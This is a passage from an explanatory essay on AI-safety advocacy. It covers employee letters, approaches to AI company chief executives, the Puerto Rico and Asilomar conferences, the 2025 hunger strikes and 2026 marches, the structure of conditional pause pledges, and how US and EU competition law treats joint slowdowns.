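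Google's two decisions are harder to explain by leverage alone. The Maven letter had about 4,000 signatures when Google's parent company had some 85,000 employees, or roughly one in 20, and hardly any of them quit. Google probably gave in because Project Maven was a small contract for such a large company. By 2026 military AI was a much bigger market, with the Pentagon requesting $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare, and Google had rivals willing to take the work. Fewer employees signed, and they had lost many of the internal channels that their predecessors had used to organise. Both decisions fit the former egg campaigner's rule that a company gives in when it expects refusing to harm it at least as much as agreeing would.

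Five letters cannot establish a general rule, particularly since people remember successful letters and forget most of the others. But they suggest advocates should compare what a company would have to give up to grant a request with the leverage behind it, instead of assuming more signatures will eventually be enough.

*Pacing the Frontier* was addressed to the US government. Its signatories had no leverage there, because they could not resign from the government, but they could offer credibility. One reader who sometimes speaks to policymakers told Mowshowitz that such letters are very useful, because officials who know they are not experts can cite them to justify acting. A sceptical reader recalled that the physicists who petitioned against nuclear weapons had little influence on policy, even though they had built the technology.

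By October the government was still relying mainly on the companies to police themselves. Trump had brought company leaders to Washington to sign a voluntary 308-word safety accord. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that the accord was "no substitute for hard law". According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), officials and six of the companies agreed on 3 December that the companies would hire external auditors by the end of the year and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These measures might make individual companies safer, but they are not the international tools for pacing that the employees requested.

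The same employees do have leverage over their own chief executives. The 546 signatories Trask counted at Anthropic could have asked Amodei to publish a regular estimate of how much of the company's research its models do, and the signatories at OpenAI could have asked Altman for the same. Such a letter would probably have attracted fewer signatures, and the companies might not have endorsed it, but the chief executives would have had to answer people they cannot easily replace.

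## Reaching chief executives

Employees can ask their chief executive a question at a staff meeting. Outsiders need someone to pass on their request, or enough publicity that the executive hears about it anyway. Few private approaches to the heads of frontier AI companies are on record, and most accounts come from the people who made the approach, so advice on how to approach a chief executive is largely inference.

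### Routes to an executive

Advocates can seek an introduction from someone who knows the executive well, has his trust and will risk some goodwill on their behalf. This makes a letter more likely to reach the executive, though he can still ignore it. In September 2025 two hunger strikers each wrote to a chief executive. Guido Reichstadter, an activist striking outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, left his letter to Amodei with the security guard in the lobby (The San Francisco Standard, *Hunger strikers in SF and London*, 2025). Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher striking outside Google DeepMind's London office, said that a close colleague of Hassabis had passed his letter on (Waite, *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’*, 2025), but nobody has confirmed this. There is no public record that either executive replied.

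A company's senior researchers can raise a request with the chief executive, who can't easily dismiss them as uninformed. In July 2026 Axios observed that co-founders and chief scientists were increasingly championing a campaign that AI sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres had led. Pachocki may have raised OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence with its chief executive, although outsiders don't know who persuaded whom. Advocates have to convince the researcher first, and they should avoid asking for confidential information, which a researcher could be fired for sharing.

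Board members and investors have more formal power, but advocates need to know how much each holds. The experience of Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, shows the limits of an investor's influence. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round. Tallinn signed the institute's 2023 pause letter, but the chief executives of those two companies, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, did not. Directors have more influence than investors because they can dismiss a chief executive, though most of the OpenAI directors who tried this in 2023 lost their own seats.

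A closed conference can give advocates several days with executives from rival companies. The organisers need money, a host whom all the companies accept and a programme worth an executive's time. A government can bring the same people together faster, but advocates have to persuade officials first and then give up control of the agenda. Campaigners can apply public pressure without anyone's permission, though an executive can ignore it or answer an easier question than the one they asked.

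### A private meeting

A chief executive may give an advocate half an hour. It makes sense to bring only one request, because an executive who hears five can agree to the easiest and take credit for cooperating. This advice is an inference, but it fits how Trazzi chose his demand. He told Waite he had looked for something that would make the world better and that Hassabis might agree to within a couple of weeks.

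The advocate should also bring a draft of the promise, short enough to read during the meeting. An executive's edits show what he objects to, and he may feel more attached to a text he helped write. Some documented cases support sharing drafts. OpenAI endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* after helping to shape its wording, and the organisers of the 2017 Asilomar conference surveyed attendees before settling the draft principles. But an executive may cut whatever would bind him, so the advocate needs to decide beforehand which words can't change.

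A list of the other executives approached may matter more than any argument. In an assurance game, each executive tries to guess what his rivals will do, and an advocate who has just spoken to them has information he wants. The list should include only what each rival has agreed to let the advocate repeat. Company heads talk to one another, so an advocate who exaggerates a rival's interest could lose access to both. No public case shows how much such a list helps.

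The advocate should try to leave the meeting with a yes, a no or a stated condition. In March 2023 the hosts of a podcast asked Pichai why he couldn't simply email his engineers and tell them to pause. According to Fortune (2023), he replied, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" That is a partly stated condition, and in a private meeting an advocate could ask which others he meant and what they would have to do.

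Suppose an advocate asks Amodei to give outside testers 20 working days with each flagship model before release, and he answers that Anthropic would do it if OpenAI did. She can ask whether OpenAI alone would be enough, whether he would accept a public promise from Altman or only a completed test, and whether she may tell Altman about the conversation. That evening, she can send Amodei a two-sentence summary and invite him to correct it. If he confirms it, she has a definite statement of his position to take to Altman.

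A clear refusal is useful too, because an advocate then knows to try the board, the government or the press. A vague reply such as "We take this very seriously" gives her nothing to report. Advocates also need to be careful with forecasts. *Michaël Trazzi's quick takes* argues that a chief executive who says he "expects" something has not committed to it.

Confidentiality makes it easier for executives to be frank, but a commitment made in secret cannot reassure their rivals. An advocate can offer to keep the discussion confidential and, at the end, ask the executive which sentence she may make public.

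### Puerto Rico and Asilomar

The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, held its first big conference in January 2015, in Puerto Rico. The organisers did not make it public until it was over, according to *Slides online from "The Future of AI"*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) says they kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's statements without permission.

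The organisers also gave company leaders a part in running the meeting. All three founders of DeepMind, which Google had bought a year earlier, sat on the scientific organising committee, along with senior researchers from Google and Microsoft. People who help organise a meeting have a reason to attend and bring colleagues. Hassabis gave a talk about how and when researchers might create human-level AI. Musk spoke in a session on the intelligence explosion, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, and DeepMind's Shane Legg on the panel. Both full days included more than two hours after lunch for free time and small-group discussions on the beach. Those hours were probably more useful than the talks to advocates who wanted to speak privately with Hassabis or Musk.

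The Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, reported that Musk decided after the conference to sponsor a $10 million grant programme for research on AI's safety and future impact. Three attendees drafted the 2015 open letter on research priorities, which reflected many of the views they had heard at the conference.

Two years later, the institute invited some of the grant recipients to a workshop at Asilomar in California, followed by a larger conference. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists as participants Altman, Hassabis, Musk, Google co-founder Larry Page, and Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI. Musk had also become a sponsor.

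Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers sought participants' agreement on the text that became the Asilomar Principles. They collected views from existing reports on how society should manage AI and reduced them to a list of principles. They surveyed the participants before the conference, then revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed it and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same principle. In a final survey, participants voted on each version, and the organisers kept only principles that at least 90 percent supported.

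This is a good way to find out what a large group can agree on, but it would be a poor way to get commitments from companies. Well over a hundred people attended, so a principle could pass even if every company leader there voted against it. Some people also agreed with the wording but not the concern behind it. Dan Weld, a computer scientist, signed the principles and agreed that researchers should not assume an upper limit on what AI might do. But the suggestion that superhuman AI might arrive very soon bothered him, because he thought it distracted from nearer problems such as job losses. A conference seeking a joint commitment would need a different rule, such as publishing nothing until certain named companies had accepted the text.

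The participants still competed after meeting each other. Musk and Sutskever, who had been in Puerto Rico, helped to found OpenAI with Altman that December, partly as a counterweight to Google. At Asilomar, Amodei joined a panel on how technical research could improve the chances of a good outcome. Four years later he and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic. The conferences may still have made later cooperation easier, since the heads of three rival companies had already discussed the danger at the same meetings. Nobody can tell how much more recklessly they might have competed without the conferences.

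### Governments as hosts

Pichai wanted to know what a pause would mean if other companies carried on. A government can address this problem by inviting the other companies too. On 4 May 2023, five weeks after his interview, US Vice-President Kamala Harris met Pichai, Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at the White House. On 21 July, seven companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, announced the same voluntary commitments, which included having outside experts help test models before release.

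The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei together on 24 May. That November he hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, which all three and Musk attended. His government asked companies to publish their safety policies before the summit. This gave rivals a shared deadline, and each could see whether the others had met it.

These are the clearest cases in which access to chief executives led to a joint promise. A president or prime minister can make the same request to every company at once, and executives know that refusing might bring legislation. But the White House's request was much smaller than the one in the pause letter, so its success does not show that it could have obtained a pause. It is also unclear how far advocates were responsible for the meetings, because ChatGPT's popularity had already made AI an urgent subject for both governments.

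Advocates can sometimes move into government. In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, published an essay in the *Financial Times* arguing that companies should slow the race to build extremely powerful AI. By June he was chairing the British government's new AI taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute. Most advocates, though, will have to persuade existing officials, and they will compete with the companies for those officials' attention. Axios reports that Altman told reporters in July 2026 that he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace AI. Officials who hear mainly from company leaders may judge what is reasonable to ask of companies by what the companies are already willing to do.

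### The hunger strikes of September 2025

Reichstadter began his hunger strike on 1 September 2025. He asked Anthropic to stop endangering lives by developing AI and to use its resources to end the global race through international negotiations. He also wanted Amodei to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. In his letter, he requested a meeting and said he would continue until Amodei agreed to one. Two weeks later, The San Francisco Standard reported that Anthropic had not publicly responded.

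Trazzi began his own strike outside Google DeepMind on 5 September, and Denys Sheremet, a campaigner from Amsterdam, joined him two days later. *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (Remmelt, 2025) reproduces Trazzi's announcement. Trazzi wanted Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to stop too. In an open letter a few days later, he specified that he meant companies in both the West and China.

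Reichstadter demanded much more of Anthropic than Trazzi did of DeepMind. Anthropic would have had to give up its main business to satisfy Reichstadter in full. Hassabis only had to make a statement, and DeepMind would not have had to stop anything unless every major rival did so too. Trazzi complained that many people thought he was asking DeepMind to stop at once.

Some researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta's nearby offices came out to talk, though Waite saw many others walk past looking at the ground. Trazzi later claimed in *The hunger strike to stop the AI race* that some DeepMind employees had supported the protest internally. He ended his strike after about a week, when he fainted and two doctors advised him to stop. Sheremet and Reichstadter were still fasting then. PauseAI, which campaigns for a global pause, said it had not organised the strikes but hoped they would make Hassabis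 and Amodei explain themselves.

A commenter under *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* argued that a hunger strike works by coercing someone or attracting attention, and that this one would do neither outside a small circle of people who already agreed. He seems to have been right about coercion, but the strikes got more attention than he expected, including coverage by The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News.

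Another critic argued that a hunger strike suits a target whom the public will see as a villain if he refuses, which makes it an odd way to approach someone whose cooperation the strikers want. Trazzi answered that he had not portrayed Hassabis as a villain. The critic also thought that the other companies would almost certainly never stop unless the US government told them to, and that Trazzi should therefore have asked Hassabis to lobby the government to stop everyone. That suggestion looks better in hindsight, since Amodei and Altman were calling for government intervention a year later.

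In January 2026, when a Bloomberg journalist asked Hassabis about a collective pause, he said "I think so". Trazzi's group, Stop the AI Race, presented this as a result of its campaign, writing in the invitation to its next protest that "public pressure works" (Stop the AI Race, 2026). The group may be right, because the question closely resembled the strikers' demand. But Hassabis was replying to a journalist, four months after Trazzi stopped fasting. Evidence that the strikes prompted the question, or that Hassabis had rejected the idea before the strikes, would make the claim much stronger.

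### Marches with the same demand

Campaigners then took the demand to other chief executives. PauseAI (2026) reported that more than 300 people marched in London that February to ask the heads of leading AI companies to publicly support a pause. In March, Stop the AI Race marched to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in San Francisco. By then it had a more precise request, which was that each chief executive promise to stop developing frontier models if every other company credibly did the same, with independent auditors checking that the companies had stopped.

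| March or rally in 2026 | Estimated turnout | Addressee | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, 28 February | More than 300 | Heads of leading AI companies | Publicly support a pause |
| San Francisco, 21 March | "Dozens" to nearly 200 | Altman, Musk and Amodei | Commit to a pause if every other company does the same |
| San Francisco, 11 July | About 400 | Heads of all major AI companies | The same conditional pause |
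| San Francisco, 17 September | Dozens | The mayor and the city's Board of Supervisors | Declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause in the city |
| 50 US cities and campuses, 20 October | About two dozen outside OpenAI | Congress | Freeze AI development until there are rules |

Campbell's *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (2026) gives the lower figure for March, and Trazzi gives the higher one. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) gives the July figure and also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had not directly responded to the group's demand.

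A precise demand helped recruit marchers. The novelist Robin Sloan wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that he would not have joined a march against AI in general and was impressed by the "elegance" of the single request. But the July crowd did not stick to that request. Thirteen groups had planned to take part, and some marchers protested about rents, job losses and the environment. Trazzi led profane chants against Altman and Amodei. An executive watching could easily have concluded that no promise about pausing would satisfy the marchers.

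Later protests turned from executives to public officials. On 17 September, while Altman and Amodei were in San Francisco to speak at a technology conference, marchers ended at City Hall. They also urged employees to leave OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). Trazzi explained that Amodei and Altman had called for government intervention but the federal government had not yet responded. Irreplaceable, a new organisation founded by climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unionists, organised the October protests and directed them at Congress, KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports. City officials are easier to reach than the president, but a pause in San Francisco alone might move the work elsewhere.

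### Friendly access or confrontation

Friendly access has a longer record than confrontation, and has produced research funding, widely supported principles and relationships between advocates and future chief executives. Confrontations have produced news coverage and perhaps one short answer from Hassabis. There is no documented case of either approach alone making a chief executive bind his company to a joint safety measure. Governments came closest to achieving this, because they could invite chief executives politely while also being able to pass a law.

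This comparison is somewhat unfair to the protesters. Executives were more willing to meet advocates in 2015, when agreeing with them required almost no sacrifice and there was no race worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The protesters, who had little money and drew crowds of a few hundred people at most, arrived when executives had more to lose.

The choice between private talks and public protest depends on what advocates want. An embedded evaluator has to work with a company's staff for months, so the people who negotiate that arrangement need a decent relationship with its managers. Private goodwill may not get an executive to say publicly whether he would stop if his rivals did, because he can avoid the question until someone asks it publicly. Protesters can make journalists more likely to ask. The same person would find it hard to do both, since a company has little reason to let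 someone who chants insults at its chief executive sit in on its safety meetings.

### When access changes the message

Advocates who depend on a company's goodwill have a reason to avoid saying things its leaders dislike. Connor Leahy and Gabe made this charge in a 2023 essay. Leahy ran Conjecture, the company that had tried to organise public discussions between alignment researchers. They said they had met too many people who privately wanted AI development to stop but thought this was impossible. According to the essay, these people argued in public for something milder and kept quiet about their real view so that companies and politicians would keep taking them seriously.

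Leahy and Gabe called this lying for personal gain. They argued that it also harmed anyone who did ask for a stop, because companies and officials could dismiss that person as an extremist whom even other safety advocates did not support. Their main example was the "responsible scaling policy", an early kind of frontier safety framework that sets out when a company will keep building more powerful models. They believed that many safety advocates praised these policies much more loudly than they expressed their own wish for development to stop.

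Several readers objected. One pointed out that somebody who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass. Another, who worked in animal advocacy, doubted that other social movements would have made any progress if they had refused to compromise. A third suspected that many advocates stayed silent about stopping because they did not believe in it, and worried that the essay would lead to people who honestly disagreed being accused of deceit.

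The wage example is persuasive as long as the campaigner admits to wanting $20 when asked. Likewise, an advocate who wants a halt can ask Altman for better testing, but she misleads him, and later the public, if she implies that better testing would satisfy her. She can guard against this by publishing her full view before she seeks a meeting. An executive who would meet her only if she kept quiet about that view would probably not agree to much.

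Executives soften their message too. One commenter recalled a US Senate hearing in May 2023 where a senator brought up Altman's past warning that superhuman AI might threaten humanity's existence, then asked about jobs. Altman answered about jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, told the senators that Altman had never said what his worst fear was. Altman said it was causing "significant harm to the world" only after he was asked again, and he still didn't mention extinction. Advocates who meet an executive privately may need to be as persistent as Marcus.

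### How far to rely on company heads

In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that plans to prevent a catastrophe should not need the consent of company heads. They say that a plan that fails because Altman refuses was never a real plan. They want governments to agree on a worldwide halt to the race towards superintelligence, and they expect company leaders to object loudly to any plan that would work.

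They also doubt that a willing executive could do much. If Altman tried to shut OpenAI down, they expect that OpenAI and Microsoft would resist and might replace him. Even if he succeeded, another company would carry on. Musk and Zuckerberg would be harder to replace because they control their companies firmly, but rivals would still carry on if either of them stopped.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the leaders are not honest enough to make deals with. They base this partly on private dealings that outsiders can't check. At least one of them has dealt with the head of every leading AI company. If officials need advice from one of these leaders, they consider Hassabis the "least bad" choice because he has kept his word more consistently. They call this a low-confidence recommendation and add that some people were frightened enough of Hassabis to found rival companies.

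The case for engagement is strongest when advocates ask for much less than a halt. Amodei can give an embedded evaluator a desk and access to unreleased models this month, while a law might take years. Conditional promises also partly address the worry about rivals, since no company would have to stop alone. If outsiders can inspect what a company does, advocates don't have to rely as much on its chief executive's honesty.

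Since 2025, Amodei and Altman have both asked the government to help control the speed of development, which also does not fully fit the prediction that company heads would oppose strong measures. They have not accepted the worldwide halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want, and a vague call for government action may carry little risk for them while officials show no sign of acting. But an official who wants to regulate can quote those statements to the companies if they later oppose a law.

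Yudkowsky and Soares addressed their warning mainly to people with influence in government, and it is most convincing when applied to them. A legislator who lets the companies decide which rules are acceptable gives them a veto over limits on their own work. Advocates can ask Amodei to give evaluators better access while also asking Congress to require it of every company, whether or not he agrees.

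## Making each pledge depend on the others within competition law

A conditional pledge is a promise to act if specified others act too. It answers Pichai's objection to pausing while rivals carry on, because no company has to slow down alone. A chief executive who doubts that rivals will join can make one fairly safely, since he isn't bound if they refuse. But the terms are hard to write, and companies that promise each other to hold back their products may be breaking competition law.

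### The parts of a conditional pledge

A conditional pledge needs six parts. The parties are the companies that make the pledge and those whose behaviour it depends on. The trigger is the event that brings the pledge into force, such as a third signature or a failed safety test. The action is what each company must then do. Verification is how the companies find out whether the trigger has occurred and whether the others are complying. The duration is how long the pledge lasts, and the exit terms are the conditions under which a company may leave early.

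An invented pledge might read: "Starting 30 days after OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish the same promise, Anthropic will give two outside organisations 20 working days with each flagship model before release, and both organisations will publish statements describing the access they had. The promise lasts two years. If either rival releases a flagship model without such statements, Anthropic may withdraw after 30 days' notice."

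Companies will probably argue most about the terms for leaving the agreement. A company that keeps its word has no remedy against a rival that cheats unless it can leave. But if leaving is too easy, one disputed report could end the whole arrangement. A notice period gives the accused company time to explain itself and the others time to check the report.

### Five companies and their thresholds

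Among five hypothetical companies, A will join a slowdown only if at least two companies take part, including itself. B and C each require at least three, D requires all five, and E will never join. A group of a given size can form only if at least that many companies would accept a group of that size.

| Size of group | Companies that would accept it | Can it form? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No |
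| 2 | A | No, one short |
| 3 | A, B and C | Yes |
| 4 | A, B and C | No, one short |
| 5 | A, B, C and D | No, one short |

A, B and C can therefore commit. D would join only a group of all five, so E's refusal keeps D out as well.

The three willing companies still need a way to start. If nobody has joined yet, A is waiting for one other company and B and C are each waiting for two, so they could all wait for years. Each could give a signed pledge to a neutral person, who publishes the pledges together once she has enough to meet every signatory's threshold. They could also join one after another if A were willing to go first and B needed only one partner, because C would then have the two it needs.

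A small change in one threshold can have a large effect. If D lowers its threshold from 5 to 4, four companies can commit. If C raises its threshold from 3 to 4, the number that can commit drops from three to zero, because only A and B would accept a group of three and only A would accept a group of two. Advocates who know the thresholds can therefore work out which companies are worth persuading. Persuading E's chief executive would bring in all five companies, but persuading D to accept a group of four is probably easier and would bring in four.

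Redefining the required group can have the same effect. Suppose D wants every frontier company to join, and E's models are well behind the others. If D agrees that "frontier" means companies that have trained a model above a certain size, which E has not done, D's condition covers only A, B, C and D, and all four can commit. The definition can also prevent an agreement. If B insists on E's participation in particular, B will never join, and A, C and D cannot form a group without B.

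Governments writing treaties also choose between requiring enough parties to join and requiring particular ones. The Paris climate agreement required ratification by any 55 parties that together produced 55 percent of the world's emissions, and it came into force less than a year after its adoption. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states, and it is still not in force because several have never ratified it. An AI pledge modelled on the Paris agreement might require any three companies that together control most of the computing power used for frontier training.

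In practice, advocates do not know the thresholds, and executives have reasons to misstate them. A chief executive who does not want to slow down can say he will do so once every company in the world has stopped. He gets credit for being reasonable and expects never to have to act. Advocates can test his sincerity by asking which company's absence would make him refuse and what evidence would convince him that the others had stopped.

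### OpenAI's charter and Hassabis's answer

Three statements by company leaders come close to conditional pledges. The table breaks each into the six parts. Hassabis was answering a journalist who asked whether he would back a pause if every other company and country paused too.

| Part | OpenAI's charter (2018) | Hassabis (January 2026) | Anthropic's policy, version 3 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
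| Parties | OpenAI and any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" | Google DeepMind and everyone else | Anthropic alone |
| Trigger | The project "comes close to building AGI" first | Everyone else pauses | Anthropic has a "significant lead" and sees a serious risk of catastrophe |
| Action | "Stop competing with and start assisting" the project | Support a pause | "Delay" development |
| Verification | None | None | Anthropic's own published risk reports |
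| Duration | None | None | Until the danger is under control or the lead is gone |
| Exit | Left to "case-by-case agreements" | None | Loss of the lead |

OpenAI's charter gives one typical trigger for its promise, a "better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but doesn't specify who would estimate that chance. If Anthropic announced that it had reached this point, OpenAI could reply that Anthropic was too optimistic or did not share its values. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that people who worry about OpenAI changing the conditions of its promise have a more basic problem, because OpenAI never set clear conditions.

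Hassabis's "I think so" is at most a tentative endorsement. He did not say whether a pause would mean stopping all large training projects or only delaying new releases. His condition is also extremely hard to meet, because any one company in any country could block it. An advocate could follow up by asking whether he would pause if the four other main American companies did. That would leave out Chinese companies and show whether they were the real obstacle.

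### Anthropic's change of policy

In 2023, Anthropic promised in its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the necessary safety measures in place, whatever its rivals were doing. The promise was never quite absolute, and in a 2024 revision Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival built an equally dangerous model without equivalent protection.

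Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it believes that it is well ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is serious. The policy also separates the safety measures Anthropic will take by itself from those it recommends for the whole industry.

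Anthropic's main reason was the same as Pichai's. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping would not help anyone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic argued in the policy that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. It also said that some of the strictest safeguards were very hard to achieve without the rest of the industry, and that the political climate had turned against regulation.

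Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, worried about losing the fixed thresholds that would have forced Anthropic to stop. He thought danger might now rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Other critics complained that Anthropic had given up the promise just as keeping it might have become expensive.

Anthropic's reasoning is sound for an assurance game, but it does not lead to the promise Anthropic chose. If the trouble with a pause is that rivals would carry on, the natural replacement is a promise to pause if OpenAI and Google DeepMind do. A promise that depends on having a lead reassures them much less. OpenAI cannot observe whether Anthropic's managers believe they are ahead, and if all three companies adopted the same policy while roughly level, none would have a significant lead, so none would have to delay. Version 3 resembles the part of Fudenberg and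 Koh's model in which a leader may pause until its rival catches up, but it has no equivalent of the part in which firms that are level also hold back to the speed of safety research.

A company that would abandon an unconditional pledge under pressure helps its rivals by saying so, because they can stop relying on the pledge. Some critics treat any condition as a retreat, which seems too harsh for this reason. Advocates could ask Anthropic to choose one measure it recommends for the whole industry and name the companies whose agreement would be enough for it to adopt that measure.

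### How US law treats a joint slowdown

A rival's promise to pause if OpenAI does might reassure OpenAI, but it might also break antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on such agreements, prohibits those "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal per se, whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that the choice between these standards would decide the outcome, since a safety argument is unlikely to save an agreement that a court sees as a plain limit on output.

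Safety might not count for much even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of unsigned answers from competition experts, one contributor says this decision arguably prevents officials from accepting less competition in exchange for safety.

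*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) identifies a possible way to avoid the per se rule. Courts have sometimes declined to apply it when an arrangement was unfamiliar or when an industry's product could not exist without cooperation. The leading case involved college football, where teams have to agree on the rules to have a game at all, though the colleges still lost. AI companies could argue that no court has experience with safety pauses, but they do not need an agreement with their rivals to produce a model.

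The law depends heavily on how a pause comes about. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models. They investigate, add protections and resume once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Felstead assessed four ways to arrange this:

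1. Each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. The legal risk is low because there is no agreement.
2. The companies sign a contract to pause. The risk is considerable, because a court may see a simple agreement to limit output.
3. Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor and promises to pause when the auditor reports that any company's model has failed. This may still count as a joint limit, since one company's failure stops another's work, but an independent auditor and objective tests would strengthen the defence.
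4. A law or regulation requires the pause. Obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

The neutral person who collects signed pledges in the five-company example is in much the same position as the auditor in the third arrangement. The companies cannot make their promises legal by sending them through her instead of to each other.

A conditional pledge is closer to an agreement than an ordinary company policy, which a company decides on its own. If Anthropic announces that it will slow down provided OpenAI does too, it has made something like an offer, which OpenAI can accept by slowing down. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal bodies that enforce competition law, has acted against offers that nobody accepted. In 2006 it settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had explained on a call with investors how the company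 would stop cutting prices if its only rival cooperated. Limiting dangerous training is a much more sympathetic aim than keeping prices up, but company lawyers will notice the resemblance.

Felstead argues that the promise in OpenAI's charter to "stop competing" with another project might be a decision OpenAI makes alone. But to "start assisting" that project, OpenAI would presumably need the other company's consent, and the two might then have an agreement to limit output.

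### Safety research and standards

Companies can do a lot together without agreeing on how fast to develop AI. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. Felstead suggests they may have left out unreleased models for fear of competition law, though companies also have commercial reasons to keep those models from rivals.

The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the antitrust risk of joint research. Courts must judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of three times that amount. The Act also covers standards organisations, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. A joint project to test whether models deceive their users could therefore qualify, but an agreement to delay every model that fails probably would not.

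Companies can usually share information about threats too. In 2014 the FTC and the Department of Justice said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and the following year Congress created an antitrust exemption for such sharing. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this as a useful model for reports about flaws in AI systems, but not for discussions of release dates, investment in training or the pace of development. For example, OpenAI could probably warn Anthropic about a way to bypass a model's safeguards, but telling Anthropic when it planned to release the repaired model would be riskier.

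Companies also get sued when they use standards against competitors. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit said that plastic conduit was dangerous and packed a fire-safety association's annual meeting with supporters, who voted to keep it out of the association's code. The Supreme Court refused to give them antitrust immunity, and a jury's verdict against one of the companies stood. A body that wrote AI safety standards would face the same suspicion if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google controlled the votes and its tests excluded models that anyone can download.

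### How EU law differs

Companies that sell in Europe must also comply with EU law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "production, markets, technical development, or investment". A joint slowdown fits that description at least as well as it fits the US concept of an output restriction. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

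EU law gives companies a clearer way to argue that an agreement does more good than harm. They have to prove that it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that every restriction is indispensable, and that substantial competition remains. A pause limited to one dangerous capability, with an independent test for ending it, would have a better chance than a general promise to go slower. It would still be hard to prove that a catastrophe would otherwise have been likely.

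The EU has a competition law exemption for joint research, which it renewed in 2023. Competitors qualify automatically only while their combined market share is no more than 25 percent, and they generally lose the exemption if they agree to limit output. Two or three of the leading AI companies together might well exceed that share, and would then need to assess whether their particular project complies with competition law.

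In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust gases better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the others. The Commission did not object to some of the carmakers' other cooperation, such as a common design for the pipe through which drivers add the cleaning fluid. AI companies that made a joint safety pledge would also be agreeing on how far to develop a technology, although they would say they were making their products safer, whereas the carmakers had colluded to make theirs dirtier than they could have been.

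### What the American authorities did in 2026

In his September essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Three days later, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, as The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports. He thought they were asking for barriers to protect them from new competitors.

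Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, was more welcoming. On 17 September he said the administration was considering updating the 2014 guidance on cyberattacks to cover threats from AI. Any frontier company that asked to discuss its concerns would get a meeting, but none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Jonathan Kanter, a predecessor of Woodward, argued that the companies needed no exemption because the law did not prohibit genuine cooperation on safety.

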